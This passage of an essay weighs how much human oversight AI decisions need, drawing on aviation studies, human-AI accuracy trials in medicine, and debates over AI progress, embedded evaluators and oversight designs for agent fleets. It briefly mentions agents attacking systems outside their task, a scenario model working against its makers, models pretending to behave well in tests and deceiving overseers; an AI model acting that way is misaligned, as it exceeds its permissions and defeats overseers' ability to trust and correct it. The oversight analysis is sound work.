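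- Two pilots check each other's actions and decisions. The researchers found no technology or procedure that would replace this.
- The pilot at the controls could not leave the seat during a period of up to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

EASA adopted the conclusion, with the current cockpit as its reference, and listed five areas of concern. Four of them (incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep and physiological needs) arise from the human body, and only the fifth, cross-checking, concerns judgement. The study is therefore evidence about the weaknesses of a lone pilot at least as much as about the limits of automation, and it does not show that computers fly worse than pilots.

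Part of the conclusion also rests on missing information. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up, so Rutten and his co-authors could not estimate how well those systems would work. When a machine must be proven reliable, missing information counts against it. That gives manufacturers a reason to disclose what they have, but it also means that a system labeled "not demonstrated" may be either safe or dangerous.

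One of the simulator experiments shows more closely what the second pilot does. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies each in an Airbus A350 simulator, a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. The first officer was alone when each emergency began. The captain returned about two minutes after the first officer's call but, to allow for grogginess, could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after it. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting. In four of those eight runs, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off a second alarm.

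The changed diversions suggest that a second person catches mistakes that today's cockpit systems let through. However, the authors claim no statistical weight for results from nine crews. Both scenarios also began with one pilot alone, so the results don't show how many poor airport choices a normal crew, with both pilots present throughout, would have made.

The captains also did not fully observe the 15-minute wait their new role required in 11 of the 18 runs, and several pilots called a fixed wait artificial. Designers who count on a fallback operator to wait until fully alert should expect that a captain who returns to find a colleague in difficulty will often step in early.

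This test was easier than real service. The captains did not have to wake from sleep and take over. The aircraft diagnosed the hydraulic failure automatically, and some crews thought a vaguer fault would have been harder. Pilots also said the same emergency would have been much tougher in older, less automated Airbus models. No first officer had to worry about waking a captain unnecessarily. Almost all the pilots named that pressure as a hazard, and a simulator cannot reproduce it. On the other hand, the crews were new to the procedures and would presumably improve with practice. On balance, the first camp can fairly say that good simulator results would not have settled the question.

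Waiting costs little in this case. Supporters quoted by Forbes expect large savings on pay and training, but Rutten and colleagues expected almost none. They assumed that regulators would not change the limits on pilots' working hours and that airlines would have to pay for new systems and training. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that in January 2025, a few months before Rutten and colleagues' final report, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, the agency wants the value of "smart cockpit" technology proven on ordinary flights with two pilots. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is also moving towards separate AI requirements for different domains of aviation.

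### Where an expert makes the result worse

The second position grew out of a different kind of work, where experts make the same kind of prediction many times and the outcomes can be checked later. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study he found. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the formulas did not need carefully chosen weights, since adding up a few sensible factors with equal weight often beat expert judgement. In 1996 William Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons and found that the formal method almost always did as well or better.

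Chignell and colleagues see consistency as a key reason models can outperform experts. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert's answer shifts with mood, illness and forgetfulness. A model can therefore outperform even the expert it learned from. But an expert's departures from their usual pattern can also reflect accurate knowledge of unusual cases, which improves the result. The expert should stay in charge when that is so, and the model should take over when the departures are mostly inconsistency.

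Meehl gave a famous example of when someone should override a formula. The formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person using it knows that he has just broken his leg. Meehl and his successors accepted such exceptions, but they doubted that experts could tell real exceptions from the many cases that merely feel exceptional.

These older studies mostly compared a person with a formula. In a third arrangement, an approver sees the machine's answer and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the scores' standard deviation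 so that studies with different scales can be compared.

On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = +0.64). The first result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). People in the second group still did much better with the AI than without it, so a hospital can correctly report that a tool helps its doctors even though the doctors are making the tool's answers worse.

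One experiment in the collection shows the pattern across different tasks. Participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision, which is the approver's role.

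Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to improve it when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. The benefits office might therefore get better letters if caseworkers and software draft them together, but worse decisions if they decide claims together. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

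The figure of −0.23 compares the combination with whichever member turned out to be better, so a designer should not read it as the loss from keeping a human. Before the office has measured both, it does not know which is better. If it cannot tell whether its claims are more like hotel reviews or more like birds, the combination protects it against choosing the wrong one. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis explained only part of the variation. Only three experiments divided a task in advance between the AI and people, and they showed a small gain, again within the range of chance.

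### Doctors with and without a language model

All the experiments in that review appeared before mid-2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI. Medicine has the most newer trials. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares physicians who had no AI advice with physicians who received it in different formats. A language model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), but both intervals include zero. The format of the advice made a large difference, which is in tension with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations had no effect on average. Comparisons of this kind can show whether advice improves physicians' work, but not whether physicians with advice do better than the AI alone.

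In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a trial that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on diagnosis, both alone and as an aid to physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual reference tools and half with the usual tools only. Raters who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By this measure it was much better at diagnosis than the physicians, but access to it barely improved their scores.

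The paper reporting the trial suggested that poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions might explain the gap, but the trial tested none of these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined part of the prompting explanation using chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others selected passages, wrote a summary or typed short queries as if into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores. Leaving out information therefore does not seem to explain the gap, which makes it more likely that the problem was how physicians used the answers.

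Later results have been more favorable to combining clinicians with AI. In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a second trial, with 92 physicians, on decisions about treatment and care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The newer trial *From Tool to Teammate* tested a different workflow with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it went second, and 75% when clinicians used traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which did not differ significantly from either team's accuracy.

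| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 as an extra tool | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, structured exchange of opinions | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85% |

The last two rows use different cases and scoring, so they do not prove that the structured exchange closed the gap. They do suggest that a bad result for one form of review is weak evidence about another. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI-written second opinions, reviews all three trials and notes that the combination did not automatically beat the AI alone in either of the later two. Those who would keep the clinician can argue from this that doing so did no measurable harm, while those who would step back can argue that a hospital would be paying clinicians for a contribution nobody can detect. With 70 participants,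 a real difference of a few points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Wrong overrides, rare cases and missing context

The second camp's main reply to the first is that experts override the machine in the wrong cases. Every change a person makes to the machine's answer either corrects an error, spoils a correct answer or replaces one error with another. The accuracy of person and machine together therefore equals the machine's accuracy plus the share of cases corrected minus the share spoiled, the same two shares that appear in the break-even formula. These changes lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points on the birds.

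People can also err by failing to change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestions. Each physician corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. They sometimes also replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion, but less often than they corrected an error. A supporter of the second view would point out that the human check left more than half of the physicians' own errors in place.

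The first camp can accept these figures and still object that an average weights every case equally. Suppose a caseworker corrects wrong decisions on two claims in a hundred and introduces errors on six. She lowers accuracy by four points, but she is worth keeping if a correction matters more than three times as much as an error. That could well be so if most of her corrections help people who would otherwise have lost their homes, and an appeal would fix most of her errors within a week.

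Most experiments cannot reveal such a pattern because they are too small to contain the rare cases for which designers keep a human. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some studies estimate accuracy from as many as 500 images and others from as few as 15. A type of case that occurs once in a thousand images has about a 39% chance of appearing among 500 and about a 1.5% chance among 15. Even if it appears once, a single case is almost no evidence of whether the human or the machine handles that type better.

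But the same lack of data weakens the first camp's claim. These experiments have not shown that people do better than machines on the rare cases, only that the averages leave the possibility open. Flight 447 shows that a strange situation can defeat the human too. Unless the first camp says what would count as proof of reliability, no result could ever justify removing the human. EASA's researchers partly avoid this problem by setting a standard for detecting an incapacitated pilot, which is to match a human colleague, who needs about 90 seconds.

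Another dispute concerns what laboratory tasks leave out. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* stresses that the medical trials used written cases and simulated consultations, and so do not establish how well assistance works in actual care. GPT-4 scored 92% "alone", but only after somebody had examined the patient, asked the questions and written down what seemed relevant. Of the four stages of automation, the trials support automating the analysis and perhaps the choice of diagnosis, but they did not test automating the collection of evidence, where uncertainty is often greatest. A benefits office could take both views seriously by having a person interview claimants and letting the software work out what they are owed.

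However, not all of the missing context favours the human. Physicians in the 2024 trial had an hour for up to six cases, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes, and no ward full of patients waiting. A tired doctor near the end of a night shift might add less than those physicians did. Laboratory results could therefore understate what doctors add in one hospital and overstate it in another.

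The burden of proof should depend a good deal on how well the present arrangement works. Flights with two pilots are already extremely safe, so even a small additional risk would be a large step backwards, and the researchers expected little gain from the change. Unaided doctors in the two diagnosis trials scored about 75%. If doctors in hospitals scored even roughly the same, waiting for complete proof before using a better system would harm patients. The benefits office should therefore find out how often its caseworkers decide claims wrongly before it sets a standard for the software. Offices seldom have that figure, because they check a new machine much more closely than the staff it might replace.

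### Measurements that would move each side

Someone who puts the burden of proof on the machine should be swayed by a good record of parallel running, which EASA has in mind for new cockpit technology. Airlines would log each time one pilot corrects the other and check whether the new system would have flagged the same error in time. If it caught nearly all of them over many flights, including the vague faults that worried the simulator crews, the case for keeping the second pilot as a checker would be much weaker. A larger simulator study would also help if some crews flew the same emergencies with both pilots at the controls. For the benefits software, the equivalent test would compare its error rate with the caseworkers' on unusual claims that the supplier has never seen, because another high average on ordinary claims should not sway this camp.

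Supporters of the second view need to know, for each type of case, how often people correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they spoil its right ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes close to providing these counts. In its randomised crossover trial, AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.31. The paper also reports how often the AI was right and the pathologist stayed wrong ("missed opportunities"), and how often a pathologist was right unaided but wrong with assistance. To judge an approver's value, researchers would also need to count the cases in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist's final answer was right. If those cases clustered among rare or dangerous diseases, supporters of the second view would have good reason to keep people for those diseases.

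Researchers also have to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided, then diagnosed them again the same day with a language model's suggestions. Part of any improvement could come from the second look alone. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) avoids the problem with a randomised study of 101 physicians that allows comparisons between conditions both for the same physician and for the same case.

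Both camps should study real cases where they can, rather than rely only on written ones. The benefits office could record the software's proposal and the caseworker's decision for every claim, then have assessors judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which was which. It should sample unusual claims more heavily, since it would otherwise see too few of them. If caseworkers corrected more errors than they introduced on claims with missing documents, but not on other claims, both managers would have reason to keep human approvers for the first group and let the software decide the rest.

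## Disagreement about future pace: oversight planned for gradual or for rapid progress

The benefits office could use a blind comparison of its caseworkers and its software to find out which claims need an approver this year. But it could not tell from the results how long to keep that arrangement, because the supplier plans to replace the model before the contract ends. Some writers expect AI to spread through working life over decades, which would give the office time to adjust its oversight roles as it gained experience. Others expect systems that will soon do weeks of work unsupervised and know more than their overseers. If this second group is right, people will make the most important decisions before the software handles its first claim.

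### Why better models may change workplaces slowly

The fullest statement of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but slowly. In a companion guide that September, they added that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. They describe what they consider the median outcome and leave out military AI.

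Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, firms turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Invention can be fast while adoption stays slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

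"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes settings. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on conclusions doctors had already reached. Organisations that have seen failures like this have good reason to introduce complex models slowly where errors are dangerous.

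Adoption also takes time where errors do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines. In two years, the benefits office might likewise receive a model that can assess self-employed claims, and then need several more years to test it on local rules, change its procedures and retrain its staff.

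The comparison with electricity has drawn objections. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors and other professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions, which does not require rebuilding a factory. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) adds that the year's largest gains came in coding agents, which most people never see, so AI looked more normal to them than it was. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, arguing that a product's availability is a poor measure of how much people use it, and that learning to use it well takes time even if it is free. But their figure for working hours comes from 2024 and is weak evidence for a designer making choices now.

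### Control as a growing share of human work

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to move into new jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of those jobs to consist of controlling AI. They compare this with factories, where machines took over most of the manual labour and people now program robots, watch assembly lines and respond to breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is already a large part of commissioning software.

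They do not expect these people to approve every action. Approval of everything, they argue, takes away most of the benefit of automation. It therefore turns into a rubber stamp, or a less careful competitor wins the business. They call it "one particular oversight model, and an extreme one". In its place they suggest a mixture of measures, many of them borrowed from older fields of engineering:

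- Before a system runs, designers give it only the access its task requires and make its actions reversible where they can.
- While it runs, monitors alert a person to unexpected behaviour. Automatic circuit breakers stop it if it crosses a safety threshold, and the system itself passes uncertain or risky decisions to a human operator.
- Auditors test it before deployment and at intervals afterwards. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can help to check more capable ones.

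In the terms of the oversight roles, this plan replaces most approvers with supervisors, auditors and people who set goals and limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, with help from regulation, to drive most spending on oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the company with the strongest safety record, Waymo, also did best commercially. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Market pressure would therefore support an oversight role much more reliably for a payroll agent, whose missed payments quickly draw complaints, than for an agent that leaves a security hole, which may cost its owner nothing for years.

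Their confidence also depends on the claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. They accept that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which most work does not require. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

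In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was often more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had some personal information about the person it was addressing. This does not strictly contradict the prediction, since a participant who reports a new opinion has given nothing up. A more basic difficulty is that the prediction compares AI with people who are using AI, so any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the person. An overseer needs the more specific ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

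Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments pursue two goals without first settling who is right. The first is to reduce uncertainty by gathering evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. The second is resilience, which they define as acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. They reject attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because doing so would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few safeguards. They also doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between the two views. Wide access to AI would strengthen many defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it would be dangerous if the systems could escape human control.

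### Moving human authority to training and release

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of planning for rapid progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that a more capable swarm could do the same on a far larger scale within 6 to 12 months.

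The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described where such acceleration might lead in *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario Alexander helped write. In it, AI agents take over most of the research at a leading AI company, and the human researchers can no longer follow the work well enough to contribute much. The company uses an older, weaker model to monitor the newest one. When evidence accumulates that the new model is working against its makers, a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario suggests that the group thinks humans might still decide whether a system stays in use, based on evidence that other machines helped gather. It is not evidence that these events will happen.

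The break-even calculation shows why people who expect this do not simply ask for more approvers. The weaker version of the benefits software errs on 5% of claims. With the same costs as before, reviewing its decisions stops being worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than about 21% of the errors. Below about 11%, review does harm even if the reviewer works for free. A quicker review screen would help an approver who has too much to read, but not one who reads the file carefully and still cannot see the error.

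Supporters of this view therefore want people to make decisions earlier and about larger things. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when their staff start using it, and before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it for dangers such as loss of control. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release, and could hold back any model whose abilities passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

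The remaining principle, a speed limit, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, although it could use the model for safety work immediately. Even if training took no time, this wait would limit a company to between four and six such models a year. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 a year by the same arithmetic. The trial can give researchers time to study a new model before it speeds up other work, but it would hardly restrain a company whose models were improving themselves quickly.

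Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). According to Mynavi News, it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Because Anthropic can end its own restraint at any time, the oversight role it has created is weaker than a regulator's would be, and Amodei says that self-regulation is not enough.

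Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the congressman Greg Casar, who considers a slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this. Mowshowitz also expects that a company could easily evade mandatory risk reports if it wanted to.

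Others doubt that restraint is needed, or question the motives behind it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, among those who disagreed with the call to slow down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a commercial motive. Amodei's proposals may well suit his company, but that doesn't settle whether they would work. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more substantial objection, although they wrote before his essays. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against uncontrollable systems would do more harm than good by concentrating power in a few companies and agencies.

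### Outsiders inside the company

Amodei's plan depends on someone checking whether companies keep their promises. He proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how a company trains its models, as well as the finished products. They could therefore start work before a model is complete.

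In October 2026, Anthropic gave this access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

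Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives four conditions that Anthropic says evaluators of advanced models must meet. They need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to behave well. They also need independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Each condition has already caused some difficulty:

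- *Expertise and numbers.* Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, which Anthropic offers as its model, have whole teams of resident examiners.
- *Independence.* The AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them.
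- *Access.* Mowshowitz argues that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, since they have trade secrets to protect.
- *Publication.* Reuters, whose report CNA carries, learned that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

In a separate study, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its estimate of the company's rate of progress in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable,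 but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. This is better than trusting only Anthropic, but much weaker than being able to check the evidence themselves.

Evaluators also have no power to stop anything, so in Manheim and Homewood's terms they provide oversight without control. Unless a regulator has the blocking power in Amodei's other principles, an embedded evaluator's influence comes mostly from the prospect of publicity.

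### Losing influence without a sudden leap

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that does not require rapid progress. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and create. If AI gradually replaces people in those activities, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests. Human influence could then shrink even if no machine rebels and each new model is only slightly better than the last. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from automated firms has less to fear from strikes, and the firms have more influence over its laws.

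This argument is a problem for both plans. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on markets to keep people in control, but companies in a market will employ overseers only while their work is worth their wages. Amodei relies on human authority over training and release, but an institution can keep that authority formally in place after it has stopped depending on the people who hold it. For example, a committee might have to approve every new model, but read only summaries written by the current model and never reject a model. Its members would still have an oversight role, but it would be hard to say what difference they made.

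Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the kind of effect they describe. One objection is that people with capable and obedient AI advisers could ask them for help noticing and resisting the drift. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a firm or country that keeps people in slower and more expensive roles may lose ground to a competitor that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowly accumulating harms extremely serious, and more important than machine rebellion if AI is a normal technology, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

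Designers should check whether an overseer's decisions still have consequences. An office could count how often its approvers' refusals changed an outcome, and estimate how long it could keep paying benefits if they switched the software off.

### Two plans for a company that runs software agents

A payroll software company might run 200 AI agents that fix faults, write new features and install updates on customers' systems. If each agent takes 300 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals take 500 hours a day, the full working time of more than 60 people. Both views therefore imply that the company should find another arrangement.

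Neither side has published a plan for such a company. The table applies their general arguments to it.

| Decision | Planned for gradual progress | Planned for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Agents make reversible changes alone and refer risky ones to an engineer | The same, but the company does not count on the engineer to spot a well-hidden fault |
| Permissions | Each agent gets the access its task needs, and more as its record improves | Access has a ceiling that a good record alone cannot raise |
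| Monitoring | Engineers respond to alerts, and circuit breakers stop an agent that crosses a threshold | Separate AI monitors also read the agents' work, and engineers plant faults to test the monitors |
| Audits | Engineers examine a sample of changes and track the error rate | They also look for concealed behaviour and ask what outside evaluators found at the model's developer |
| A new model | Engineers try it on low-stakes work and then extend its use | A named group decides whether to admit it, after a waiting period with few permissions |
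| Staff | Many people learn to specify, monitor and audit agents' work | A small senior group can stop all the agents, and the company keeps enough engineers to run without them for a time |
| Incidents | Staff report failures so that others can learn from them | Staff report failures and near misses quickly, in case other companies' agents do the same |

The plans overlap a good deal. Both restrict what agents can access and include audits of their work and incident reporting. In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which supports transparency, audits and reporting, and says that AI should not control critical systems. The payroll company could adopt all of these measures without deciding which forecast to believe.

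The plans differ most over what a good record proves. Under the gradual plan, an agent that has installed 10,000 updates without a serious fault should get wider access, as a careful employee would. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations normally adopt technology this way, and that doing so protects them against systems that misinterpret instructions. Under the rapid plan, the same record is good evidence of the agent's competence in ordinary work but much weaker evidence of what it would do with access it has never had. Once the supplier replaces the model, the record is also for a system the company no longer uses.

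Amodei's proposals apply to the developers of the most advanced models. The payroll company has less authority. It cannot postpone the training of those models, but it can decide when to accept a new model and what to let it do. To decide well, it needs information from the developer, so even an ordinary customer has a practical reason to care whether evaluators can publish what they find.

If progress is gradual, the rapid plan delays useful upgrades, and the company pays engineers to maintain skills it seldom needs. The gradual plan has a more serious risk. If progress is rapid, it could give agents broad access when nobody in the company can recognise their mistakes. The company could recover from the small extra cost of a short waiting period, but restoring every customer's payroll records after a concealed fault could cost enough to close the business.

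### Skill beyond the overseer's, and who sets the pace

Two disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the shared measures. The first is whether people can oversee an agent more skilled than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, because people can inspect the system's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place defences outside it, such as a bank's own fraud checks on a payroll run. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but call it an engineering problem that developers can deal with during development and use.

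People already oversee others who know more than they do. A hospital board can manage surgeons without being able to operate, because it can see whether patients recover and can ask other surgeons to review difficult cases. The comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view where results are easy to see. It works less well for software with a hidden flaw, which looks fine until someone exploits it. It also assumes that reviewers don't share the surgeon's weaknesses, whereas an AI monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the same things they do. Researchers can at least test whether weaker overseers reliably catch failures in stronger systems.

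The second disagreement is about whether slow institutions limit the pace of AI. Both sides agree that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concludes that AI may therefore advance too fast for the people who should govern it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same slowness holds AI back, because its effects depend on hospitals, courts and companies that change at their own speed. They could both be right in different settings. AI can affect a hospital's patients only through the hospital's procedures, but an AI company can use it to speed up its own research without outside permission.

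METR's study of Anthropic is the best available evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI company. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reads the result as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

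Some details also support the case for gradual progress. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, a complaint Narayanan and Kapoor make about benchmarks in general. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, although METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If the employees were even roughly right, most of their individual gain did not carry over to the company's overall rate of progress. One would expect this if even organisations that are eager to use AI slow it down.

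But a company that moves twice as fast still halves the time available for designing oversight of its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the speed of deployment matters more than the speed of research, and they recommend watching adoption in consequential tasks. By that measure, the payroll company has more reason than the benefits office to plan for rapid progress, even if both buy the same model from the same developer. The payroll company works with code, where agents have advanced most visibly, and can put a new model to work as soon as it arrives. The benefits office has to comply with legislation and satisfy appeal tribunals and claimants before it changes how it decides a case.

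## Roles that some hold should stay human whatever machines can do

The benefits office and the payroll company both expect to change people's roles as they learn how well their machines perform. Some people hold that certain roles should not be revised in this way. A claimant might accept that the software makes fewer mistakes than any caseworker and still object that no person considered her case before the office refused her. Better test results would not address her objection, because she already accepts that the software is more accurate.

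### Two kinds of reason

A capability-dependent reason for a human role, such as keeping caseworkers because the software misjudges irregular incomes, no longer applies once the machine is good enough. A capability-independent reason would remain even if the machine matched the best caseworker on every kind of claim, including unusual ones. Forecasts of AI progress help to show how long a capability-dependent reason will last. When the reason is capability-independent, they mostly help to show how much accuracy the office will give up by keeping the role, which increases as the machine improves.

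People often give reasons for keeping a role human that could be either about what machines can't yet do or about what they should never do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes US senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." She may mean that soldiers with a conscience spare people whom software would wrongly kill, which researchers could test by comparing decisions. Or she may mean that killing without a conscience is wrong even when the target is lawful, which researchers could not disprove by comparing outcomes. A designer needs to know which she means, because better software could remove the first reason but not the second.

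### Respect and accountability

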